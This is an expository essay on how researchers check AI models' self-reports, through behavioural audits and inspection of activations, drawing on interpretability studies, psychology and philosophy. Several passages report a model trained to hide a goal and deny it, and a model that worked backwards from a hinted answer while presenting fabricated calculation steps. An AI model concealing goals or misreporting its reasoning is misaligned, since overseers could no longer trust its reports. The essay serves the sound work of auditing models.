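# Checking an AI system's reports about its own internal states: behavioural audits and inspection of internal processes

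## What a reported state is and the two ways to check it

AI systems that converse in ordinary language make statements about themselves, such as what they are thinking of, why they chose an answer, what they want, or whether they suspect that someone is testing them. These statements are called self-reports. An internal state is the condition of the system's computation that a self-report describes, accurately or not. Researchers can check whether a self-report is true by comparing it with the system's other output or by inspecting the computation that produced it. Nearly all the experiments so far concern large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Many of these experiments use Anthropic's Claude models.

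Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They asked for the answer in one word, and the model correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got there, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add up the tens.

The researchers found a different procedure inside the model. Using attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how internal features influence one another on the way to an output, they traced two parallel paths. One path approximated the sum, with features for adding numbers of about this size feeding a feature for sums near 92. The other path handled only the last digit. In it, a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table responded to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9, and fed a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the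 two paths give 95. The reply was partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9, but neither path includes a carried 1.

The graph covers the causes of the answer, 95, but the researchers did not trace the causes of the explanation. The case therefore shows a mismatch between the two but not where the explanation came from. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning: the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums without any such guide. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, presents this only as a possibility. The tool works on an approximate copy of the model, and the researchers estimate that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

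### How a model produces a report

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which lets each position in the text draw information from earlier positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, a small network that works on each position separately. The numbers a layer computes for a token are called activations. In most of the experiments, the internal state is a pattern in these activations.

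Layers add to what they receive and do not overwrite it. As van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, put it in symbols:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + F(h(ℓ−1))

Here h(ℓ) is the list of numbers at one position after layer ℓ, and F is what that layer computes. The final list is therefore the original plus every layer's contribution. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. It matters for self-reports because what an early layer adds can remain there for later layers to use.

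The model uses the total at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program that runs the model then picks one token. If the temperature setting is 0, it picks the most likely token; if the setting is 1, it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program adds the token to the end of the text and gives the longer text back to the model as its next input.

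A self-report is generated by the same token-by-token loop as any other text, with no separate channel for statements about the model itself. Because the program usually draws tokens at random, asking the same question twice can produce two different reports, even though the computation before the first draw was identical both times. A single report is one sample from a distribution, which is a reason to ask more than once.

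An earlier state can influence a later report by two routes. The first is through the text, because the model's own words return as input, and the report may be an inference from them that any reader of the transcript could have made. The second is through the activations, because attention at later positions can draw on what the model computed at earlier ones. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found signs of the second route in some Claude models, where altering the activations before a word changed whether the model later accepted that word as intended. So when the model was asked how it had added 36 and 59, it could in principle still have used traces of the real calculation, though its explanation may not have drawn on them.

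### What reports claim

Reports differ in what would make them true, and this largely decides how anyone could check them. Six kinds come up in the experiments.

- A report of present content names something the model is processing now ("I am thinking of X"). Lindsey added the activation pattern for text in capitals to the computation of Claude Opus 4.1, a technique known as concept injection, and asked about injected thoughts. The model reported one that had to do with loudness or shouting.
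- A report of belief or knowledge concerns what the model takes to be true or has information about. Asked which sport a certain Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.
- A report of reasons explains an answer or a choice. The carried 1 is one of these.
- A report of a lasting disposition or goal covers many occasions at once. Lindsey cites work in which Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky decisions and then asked them to describe their predisposition. "Risk-seeking" was the reply.
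- A report of absence denies that something is there ("I have no hidden aim"). Lindsey and colleagues examined a model whose trainers had given it a concealed goal, pleasing the known biases of the software that scored its answers, and had penalised it for mentioning those biases. From that model, such a denial would be false.
- A report of feeling may be a sentence ("I am content") or a number on a scale in answer to a question about mood.

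Checking some of these states takes more than matching a report to a single pattern of activations. On belief, *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) discusses a proposal by Herrmann and Levinstein that attributing a belief to a model should depend on accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, rather than on one verbal answer. A model that affirms a claim when asked but acts in every other setting as though the claim were false would fail that standard. A report of a disposition is likewise a claim about what the model would do over a range of cases, most of which nobody will ever test.

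A report that a state is absent is even harder to confirm. One clear detection of the state refutes the report, but to confirm it, a checker has to search everywhere the state might be, using a method sensitive enough to detect it.

A report of feeling contains two claims. The first is that some internal condition drives the rating, which experiments can test. In *Don't Ask* (2026), altering a model's activations along chosen directions changed the rating it gave. The paper also cites evidence from Szeider that self-reports shift when the wording of the context changes but the task stays the same. The second claim is that there is something it is like to be in that condition. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) states that the company's experiments do not settle whether Claude might be conscious. No method in these studies would settle it either, so checks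 on reports of feeling test only the first claim.

### Accuracy and grounding

A report is accurate if it matches the state or behaviour it describes. Some papers call this faithfulness. A report is grounded if the state it describes causes it, so that a different state would have led to a different report. Lindsey lists accuracy and grounding as separate criteria, and Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) adopt them in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) combines them in one definition, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state through a causal process linking the state and the report. The two criteria are worth keeping separate because a report can meet either without meeting the other.

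The Batkin reply arguably has both. The model had no facts about the man, and its reply depended on an internal condition that the researchers could manipulate. When they activated the features that normally mark a known answer, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. But the grounding is looser than it looks, because the features respond to whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model has facts about the person. When Claude recognises a name but has no other information about the person, the same mechanism can misfire and allow Claude to invent an answer.

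Lindsey's example of an accurate report without grounding is a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model". This is true, but the model may say it only because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its architecture. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) similarly reports that models' descriptions of themselves fitted other models about as well as they fitted the model that produced them. The two halves of a model's answers also agreed closely (split-half reliability of 0.8 to 0.95). Consistency is thus weak evidence of grounding, since a stock description is consistent too.

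A report can also be true by luck. Suppose a second model really did add by carrying, and had learned to explain arithmetic from the same human writing as Claude 3.5 Haiku. If asked how it added 36 and 59, it would give the same explanation, and the explanation would be correct. But the model would have given that explanation however it had done the sum, so it would still be a confabulation, which is a plausible report that does not derive from the state it claims to describe.

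Anthropic gives an example of the opposite case, a report that is grounded but inaccurate. In one trial, the injected concept was "dust", and the model answered "There's something here, a tiny speck", as though dust were physically present. The injected state clearly influenced the report, but the model described that state incorrectly.

Some reports have neither property. Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number, but Lindsey and colleagues found no trace of the calculation, though they grant that their method could have missed it. If the calculation never took place, it cannot have caused the report. The model's report of carrying the 1 probably also lacks both properties. For the square root of 0.64, however, the researchers found features for the intermediate step described in the model's written reasoning.

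A checker can't verify every report, so they test some and rely on the rest. Accuracy is all that matters for a report they can verify, but relying on the others is only justified to the extent that the reports are connected to the states they describe. A generic self-description fits ordinary models well but fails for a model with an unusual hidden goal, which is the model a checker most wants to catch.

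Some researchers set further conditions for calling a report introspection. Lindsey adds that the state's influence must not pass through text the model has already produced, and that the model must have registered the fact about its state before reporting it. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, require a test that nobody could pass from cues in the input, and they judge that current evidence falls short. Verification requires less. A report that a model infers from its own transcript may be accurate and useful, though it gives the checker no information beyond what the transcript already contains.

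### What each check has to work with

A behavioural audit uses only inputs and outputs, including any reasoning the model writes before its answer. The auditor can repeat or reword a question, compare the report with what the model later does, or ask other models the same question. Token probabilities also count as output where an interface shows them. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares models' stated judgements about language with scores of this kind.

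Inspection means reading or altering a system's activations or weights, which requires white-box access. Reading can involve training a simple classifier to detect a property from the activations. Altering means suppressing or replacing part of the computation and observing the effect. Van Duijn and colleagues treat altering as stronger evidence because it supports claims about causes, whereas reading finds correlations.

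Lindsey and colleagues applied both checks to the cosine problem. They told the model that the user had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. For the audit, they varied the suggested number, and the written reasoning consistently arrived at it. The answer to the square-root problem stayed correct whatever number they suggested. For the inspection, they traced how the model produced the cosine figure and found that it had worked backwards from the suggested answer. Because it had to multiply the cosine by 5 in the next step, it divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation. Suppressing the features on that path moved the reply away from 0.8. The audit was enough to show that the hint drove the reasoning, and the inspection identified the steps involved.

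Someone who inspects a model's internal processes can also use all the evidence available to someone who audits its behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues regard an intervention's effect on the model's output as their most important source of validation, so inspection also relies on behaviour. In practice, the two checks differ in the access and labour they require. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*, points out that most users don't have access to the specialised tools, and Anthropic estimated that understanding one traced computation takes a few hours, for prompts of only tens of words.

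Li also separates self-descriptions of behaviour from self-descriptions of mechanism, which helps settle which check suits which report. If a model used for medical diagnosis reports that the user's suggestion influenced its answer, an auditor can remove the suggestion and ask again. If the model reports that a particular neuron contributed to the answer, only an inspection can confirm it. The carried 1 is an awkward case between these, because it is a claim about steps, and both the school method and the two-path method give 95. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes judging such claims by whether the decision and the self-report share computational structure, regardless of the report's wording.

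These experiments can show which claims each kind of check can verify, and with how much confidence. They can't settle whether self-reports are trustworthy in general, or whether inspection is generally better than testing. Verifying a report can mean showing that it is accurate or showing that it is grounded, and a check may do one without the other. An auditor who watches the risk-seeking model choose a long run of gambles has good evidence that its self-description is accurate, but doesn't yet know what caused the model to give that description.

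## What an output can establish about the process that produced it

A model that answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59 could have used the school method of addition, the two parallel paths that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, or a memorised list of sums. The answer alone doesn't show which. The model's explanation has the same limitation, because it is also an output that different processes could have produced.

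The Polish philosopher Kazimierz Twardowski distinguished activities from their products in *Actions and Products* (1912). Judging produces a judgement, as singing produces a song. Some products, such as a shout, end with the activity, while others, such as a written sentence, outlast it. Twardowski hoped the distinction would help to separate logic from psychology, since a logician can ask whether one judgement follows from another without knowing how anybody came to make either. People mostly assess language models' outputs in the same way, and can mark an answer of 95 as correct without knowing how the model added. A self-report such as "I carried the 1" is also a product, but its truth depends on how the model did the calculation, which is over by the time anyone reads the report.

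### What people can report about their own thinking

Psychologists debated this question about people long before it was raised about language models. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people are often aware of the results of their thinking but have little or no direct access to the processes behind them. They borrow an example from George Miller, in which a person asked for their mother's maiden name answers at once but, when asked how they came up with it, can only say that it just came. Yet people fluently explain why they took a job or like a friend, and Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know where those explanations come from.

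In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised a list of word pairs and then did a word-association task. Eight of the pairs were meant to steer the later answers. A student who had memorised "ocean–moon", for example, might be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight raised the frequency of the target answer, on average from 10% to 20%. The researchers then asked the students why they had given each answer. Nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

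When Nisbett and Wilson asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them. These answers are weak evidence of awareness, because they didn't match the pairs' estimated effects. Depending on the target word, the number of students who claimed an influence ranged from 0% to 244% of the number Nisbett and Wilson estimated had really been influenced. For some words nobody noticed a real effect, and for others far more students reported an effect than could have experienced one.

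A second experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, tested where such answers come from. Women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five factors: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled coffee at the interview, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each reader rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, then said how much each factor had affected each rating. The researchers calculated the actual effects by comparing groups who had read different versions. They also asked observers who had not read a file how such facts would affect such ratings in general.

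| Rating | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers were right about what had shaped their ratings of intelligence but wrong about what had shaped their other ratings. Observers matched the readers' accuracy in both cases, and their predictions for intelligence correlated at 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same everyday theories of cause and effect, which happen to be correct for intelligence. They also proposed a stricter standard, under which a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than the reports of observers who have just a general description of the situation.

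In 1978 the psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. They reanalysed the data on the job applicant and found clear signs that the readers had some access to their reasons. The correlations in the table are fragile because each one rests on five pairs of averages, and an average can hide individuals who described their own reasons correctly.

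*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that demand characteristics, which are cues to what the experimenter expects, could account for Nisbett and Wilson's own data. It also calls the comparison with observers confounded, because two groups can agree without using the same method if one knows what the other has guessed. This objection is reasonable for the intelligence ratings, where everyone was right. It is weaker for the liking ratings, where readers and observers made much the same mistakes, because a shared theory explains shared mistakes better than access to cognitive processes does.

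Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, asked which reports researchers can rely on. In their model, people can put into words what they are currently attending to, which is held in short-term memory. When people think aloud as they work, their words follow that information fairly directly. Reports go wrong when the researcher asks about something the person never attended to, because the person then has to infer an answer. They also go wrong when the question comes late or is very general. Someone asked "How did you do these tasks?" after fifty puzzles has to piece together a summary from whatever they recall.

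Suppose a researcher asks people whether they used subgoals to solve a problem, and they say yes. Ericsson and Simon regard this as weak evidence, because it is easy to think of ways someone could say yes without consulting any memory of the solution. But if a person immediately names particular subgoals, and these suit the problem and fit the other evidence, the reply is hard to explain unless the person remembered them.

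Both lessons apply to language models. A model's report of a step can draw on that step only if the step left a trace in the text or the activations. The more of a reply anyone could have guessed, the less reason it gives to think that the model drew on such a trace.

### Block's lookup machine

Nisbett and Wilson studied people, who certainly think, whether or not they can describe how. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block asked whether outputs can establish even that a system thinks. He criticised a definition of intelligence that grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The definition counts a system as intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

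English has a finite number of words, so only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour of typing. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list all the conversations in which one party's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. A very simple machine then searches the list to reply to a judge. When the judge types a sentence, A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine picks a conversation that begins with A, B and C and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is up.

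The machine has a sensible reply to whatever the judge types, so the definition counts it as intelligent, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster. If the machine produces a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it and put it on the list. Block infers that the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it, a doctrine he calls psychologism.

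Psychologism need not deny intelligence to everything built differently from humans. Block's argument for it rules out at least one kind of process, and leaves open how many others would qualify. He asks his readers to imagine Martians who trade with us, contribute to our journals and make films we enjoy, and whose minds turn out to work on quite different principles. He thinks calling them unintelligent would be crude chauvinism.

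Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent", which people normally apply based on what someone does. Block answers with the example of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, so that in effect they are playing each other. Anyone who found this out would stop crediting Jones with brilliant chess, without changing what the words mean. In a later essay, Block argues similarly that the same bodily motions could be throwing or a dance to get ants off, depending on their mental cause.

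Nobody could build a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a complete table. If the judge has only 1,000 remarks to choose from at each turn, there are 10^90 possible sequences of remarks after 30 turns, and the table needs a reply for each one. The observable universe contains an estimated 10^80 atoms. So a real computer that keeps up a sensible conversation for 30 turns, on whatever the judge brings up, must work out at least some of its replies from something far more compact than a complete table.

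We can therefore rule out the complete table as an account of how any real system works. Block's conclusion still holds, because the definition he attacks was supposed to say what intelligence is, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute such a definition. *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability* (Grzankowski, 2024) accepts the machine on this basis, however large the table would be. A defender of the definition could add that the system mustn't rely on an impossibly large table, but this would be a condition on the process, and adding it would concede Block's point that behaviour alone doesn't determine whether a system is intelligent.

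The reply from size is also much weaker for self-reports than for conversation in general. The lookup table has to be enormous only because a conversation can take so many different courses. People ask a model a fairly small and predictable range of questions about itself, and a few thousand stock answers might cover most of them. A system could use elaborate computation to do arithmetic and hold a conversation, yet still answer "How did you get that?" with something close to a stored phrase, so its skill at other tasks would not be evidence that it computes its self-reports in the same way.

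### Patterns in behaviour and the process behind them

Many philosophers don't accept that the inner process matters so much. Block quotes Michael Dummett, who held that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language, we would be as justified in attributing implicit knowledge of the language to it as to a person, however different its mechanism. Harnad (1991), in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, points out that we all rely on some form of Turing test, since nobody can become another body to check whether it has a mind.

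Daniel Dennett worked out the fullest version of this view in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He argued that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes its behaviour reliably predictable over a wide range of cases. A person playing against a chess program does better by assuming that it wants to protect its queen than by trying to follow its code. On Dennett's account, the behaviour contains a real pattern that someone who tracked only the code would miss, and having the belief or desire consists in showing that pattern.

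Dennett trusted what people say about their own minds much less. In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he recommended treating first-person reports as data that a theory has to explain. The researcher records what the subject says, works out what the subject seems to believe, and takes no position on whether it is true. Dennett compared this to an anthropologist studying a people's belief in a forest god, who can describe the god in detail, on the believers' authority, without believing in him. Researchers might later find something real that fits the description well enough, or explain why people believe in the god although he doesn't exist.

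Dennett's procedure treats a report as data to be explained, which is a sensible way to handle Claude 3.5 Haiku's statement that it adds by the school method of carrying the 1. One explanation is that the model learned to imitate human explanations. But the procedure assumes that a sincere report at least expresses a belief, and a language model could produce the same words without having a settled belief about how it adds.

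Dennett's two ideas suit different kinds of self-report. A report of a disposition, such as "risk-seeking", describes a pattern of behaviour, so an auditor who finds that pattern has found most of what would make the report true. But many patterns of behaviour are not enough to establish whether a report of a process, such as carrying the 1 in addition, is true.

Grzankowski argues that the process matters for intelligence as well. He criticises a 2023 study in which Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 tasks modelled on psychological tests and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. He first questions the use of such tests on a language model. When a child passes one, we already know that the child's brain resembles an adult's and has the same evolutionary history, so it is reasonable to explain the same behaviour by the same kind of process. Similar reasoning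 applies to crows, though less strongly. A language model has no such history, and it has learned from more text than any child or crow could take in.

He also worries about mimicry, and gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. Investigators tested Hans with and without blinders, with and without his handler, and with questioners who did or didn't know the answer. Hans's success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, because he was reading unintended cues in people's behaviour. As Grzankowski acknowledges, the investigators discovered this purely by observing behaviour under different conditions. The case shows that correct answers prove little until someone has tested the rival explanations, but it doesn't show that testing them always requires looking inside.

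Grzankowski uses the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of representation to explain what a mimic lacks. A thinking system has to handle its internal symbols at least partly because of what they mean. On Dretske's account, an internal state represents a feature of the world if it reliably correlates with that feature and if learning has given it a role in producing behaviour because of that correlation. An animal that has learned to reach up when it sees fruit has such a state. Researchers can look for states like this inside a model, and Grzankowski discusses two cases in which they did.

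Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes a sentence that says John and Mary went to the shops and then breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model correctly supplies "Mary". They traced the circuit, or small part of the network, that produces this answer and found that it works in roughly three steps. It finds the names so far, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. It doesn't seem to use information about who is giving and who is receiving. Grzankowski calls this a dumb process that yields the right word.

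Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it any information about the board or the rules. They found activations that corresponded to the state of the board. When they altered those activations as if changing the pieces on particular squares, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Grzankowski cautiously takes this as the start of genuine representation, since the model appears to use the board state to choose its predictions.

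He admits that he can't give necessary and sufficient conditions for intelligence, so his verdict on each process relies on intuition. Checking self-reports requires the findings about the processes, which don't depend on that verdict. If GPT-2 Small could explain itself and said that it chose Mary because John was the one giving, the explanation would sound right, but we could tell from the circuit that it was wrong.

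An auditor could also detect the name-counting method from behaviour. In "John and Mary went to the shops. John was thirsty, so Mary gave a bottle of milk to", both names occur twice, so the method's three steps leave no name to output. Any competent reader would say "John". But an auditor would probably try that sentence only after suspecting the method.

Grzankowski gives another example in which the process matters morally. Two models assess mortgage applications, and neither approves any from Hispanic Americans. One tracks a bizarre, financially irrelevant property that happens to coincide perfectly with being Hispanic. The other represents applicants' ethnicity and uses it. A bank should shut down both, but the statement "I did not consider ethnicity" would be true only of the first. As long as the coincidence holds, a checker can't tell from their decisions which model is which.

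### How much a report supports the state it describes

Many different processes can lead to the same report, so a report rarely settles anything by itself. It can still shift the probabilities. If S stands for the state and R for the report, Bayes' rule gives the effect of the report on the odds:

odds of S after R = odds of S before R × [P(R | S) / P(R | not S)]

P(R | S) is the probability that the system gives the report if it has the state, and P(R | not S) is the probability that it gives the report if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is P(R | S) / P(R | not S). If the ratio is above 1, the report is evidence that the system has the state. If it is below 1, the report is evidence against this, and if it is exactly 1, the report is not evidence either way.

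Suppose a checker thinks there is a 0.20 probability that a model is in some state, and the model then reports that it is. Suppose also that the model would give this report with probability 0.95 if it were in the state and 0.90 if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, so the report raises the odds from 0.25 to about 0.26 and the probability from 0.20 to about 0.21. Although a model in the state would almost always report it, the report is very weak evidence, because the model would probably have given it even if it weren't in the state.

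The checker would learn more if the model didn't give the report, though that doesn't happen often. The probability of no report would be 0.05 if the model were in the state and 0.10 if it weren't, a ratio of one half, so the probability of the state would fall to 0.11.

Training tends to push the ratio P(R | S) / P(R | not S) towards 1, especially for language models. The text these models learn from is full of people describing how they think, what they want and why they did things. To predict that text, a model has to learn what people say about themselves, and it can learn this whether or not it has the states described. P(R | not S) is therefore likely to be highest for the reports that sound most natural. Later training can have the same effect. If trainers penalise a model for mentioning a hidden goal, it may deny having one about as often as a model that has none.

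Asking again doesn't help much. If ten repetitions of the report in the example were independent evidence, they would raise the probability from 0.20 to 0.30. But if the model is repeating a stock answer, the last nine add almost nothing to the first.

Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, shows that some critics of behavioural testing go too far when they conclude that behaviour is no evidence for a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to think the system could have it. One such reason might be symbol grounding, a connection between a system's words and the things they refer to. The critics also hold that test performance does count as evidence once it is known whether the system has grounding. Rushing proves that these claims together imply the absurd conclusion that a system that fails a test is more likely to have grounding than one that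 passes.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose that, among systems with grounding, those that pass a language test have a 0.9 probability of understanding language and those that fail have 0.7. Without grounding, the figures are 0.4 and 0.2. Passing is a good sign in both groups. For passing to make no difference overall, with the probability of understanding at, say, 0.5 whether a system passes or fails, only 20% of the systems that pass can have grounding, against 60% of those that fail. Rushing remarks that, by this reasoning, a rubbish bin becomes a better candidate for symbol grounding when it doesn't answer our questions.

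Rushing also criticises the milder claim that behaviour is only very weak evidence. He argues that anyone who makes it must either accept the same absurd result or believe that sophisticated behaviour is very common. The second option is true of language models' descriptions of themselves, although it is hard to believe as a general claim about the world. In the worked example, the model gives the report 91% of the time. So we can consistently treat behaviour as good evidence in general and a fluent self-description as very poor evidence.

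A checker who wants a higher ratio usually has to make the report less likely when the state is absent. One way is to ask for something specific, as Ericsson and Simon's subgoals suggest. In a hypothetical test, a model has to name which of 50 concepts a researcher has added to its computation, and nothing in the wording gives the answer away. A model that can't detect the concept will guess correctly about 2% of the time. If a model that can detect it names it only 30% of the time, the ratio for a correct answer is 15. A checker who began with a probability of 0.20 that the model could detect such concepts would raise it to 0.79 after one correct answer. Even if this model can detect the concepts, it fails to name most of them, but a correct answer from it is much stronger evidence than the earlier model's near-certain "yes".

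Checkers can also choose states in which the truth differs from what people would ordinarily say. For example, a model trained to be unusually risk-seeking would describe itself wrongly if it relied on a typical human self-description. Checkers can also put the same question to a copy of the model that lacks the state, which lets them measure P(R | not S), the probability of the report without the state, instead of guessing it. In principle, developers could go further and leave human descriptions of a state out of the training text, though it would be hard to remove every passage from which a model could piece one together.

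Even a high ratio supports only the claim that the state is present. It doesn't show that the state caused the report, because a third factor may have produced both. Some researchers call this causal bypassing.

A report R entails a state S only if P(R | not S) is exactly zero. No output can meet this standard, even in principle, because the programmers of Block's machine, which takes its replies from a stored list, could have put any report on that list. A report can still be substantial evidence about the process that produced it, for example if it is 15 times as likely with the state as without it.

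## Testing self-knowledge by comparing reports with behaviour

A model's report about itself can match its behaviour even if the model only guessed, repeated something from its training text or reread its own earlier answers. Researchers have designed three kinds of experiment to rule out these explanations.

### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. If a model knows nothing about itself beyond what its outputs show, a second model trained on those outputs should predict its behaviour equally well.

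The researchers gave a model a prompt, such as a list of animals to continue, and recorded its answer. In a separate conversation, they asked it to suppose it had received that prompt and to name the second character of its answer. They asked about a property of the answer because a model could respond to "What would you answer?" by just continuing the list. They also didn't let the model write out any reasoning, so it couldn't write the answer first and then read the second character from it.

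Before fine-tuning (further training), OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly only 32.6% of the time, which is about as good as always guessing the most common answer. After researchers fine-tuned it on examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose to 49.4%. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned on the same number of examples of GPT-4o's behaviour, predicted GPT-4o correctly only 36.6% of the time. When the roles were swapped, Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of examples doesn't seem to explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

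The models' predictions also reflected how often they gave each answer. If a model that has to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%, it should predict "a" as the second letter 70% of the time. On a task like this, training Llama on its own behaviour cut the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 23.0 to 8.7, while training to predict another model cut it only to 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answers, so Llama couldn't have learned the frequencies from them.

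In a further test, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They didn't include any questions about what the model would answer. On prompts where its answers had changed, the model's predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old answers 21.7% of the time.

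The researchers suggest that the models may simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and then identify the "u". Another model couldn't do this, because it would produce its own next word instead. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed at questions about long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

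But a model that simulates its answer learns only what it would say. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) object that the self-prediction test doesn't show whether a model can report the processes behind its answer, information an auditor usually can't get by other means. As Binder and colleagues acknowledge, an auditor who wants to know the second character of an answer can run the prompt. Llama lost its advantage in predicting itself on a more useful question, whether hints or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would change its answers. It predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%.

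### Describing a trained disposition

Betley and colleagues designed the experiments with their risk-seeking model and several others differently, training each tendency with examples that never described it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated three of these experiments on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

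In the first experiment, the researchers trained a model to choose gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. In the second, they trained a model to write code with security flaws. In the third, they trained a model to play a game in which it tries to get a person to say a particular word, such as "ring", without saying the word itself.

They then asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and "Do you write secure or insecure code?" They classed 100% of the answers about risk as self-aware, 85% of those about code, and 66% and 56% of those about two target words in the game. They got these results with a very small modification to a single layer of each model.

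The questions gave no clue to the training, and the training examples contained no sentence like "You are risk-seeking" that the model could repeat. But the answers are coarse, and a model that picked "risk" or "safety" at random would be right half the time. A model might also have learned an association from its original training text. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* suggests that this text may already link insecure code with statements about producing dangerous code, so training on the code also makes the statements more likely.

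Bozoukov and colleagues also reproduced most of the self-descriptions by adding one fixed pattern to a model's activations. The pattern may simply push the model towards the idea of risk. The model would then choose gambles and say "risk" when asked about itself, even if its answer didn't depend on its tendency to gamble.

### Stating the weights behind a choice

Plunkett and colleagues asked for much more specific reports. They set up 100 imaginary agents, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor chose between refrigerators. The two options always differed on the same five attributes. For each agent, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, and the agent chose the option with the higher score:

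score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here w₁ to w₅ are the weights, and x₁ to x₅ are the option's attributes, rescaled to be comparable. Suppose Macbeth has a weight of 100 for floor area and −80 for walkability. Two condos differ only in these attributes. The first is larger by half of the possible range for floor area and more walkable by three-quarters of the possible range for walkability. The first condo's score minus the second's is 0.5 × 100 − 0.75 × 80 = −10, so Macbeth chooses the second.

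The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each agent, without showing them the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices for each agent and used logistic regression to estimate the weights that the models had actually learned. Apart from a constant term, the regression finds the weights that best fit the choices in this formula:

P(model chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ + w₅d₅))

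Each d is the difference between options A and B on one attribute, as a fraction of that attribute's range. The estimated weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, so the models had largely learned the preferences.

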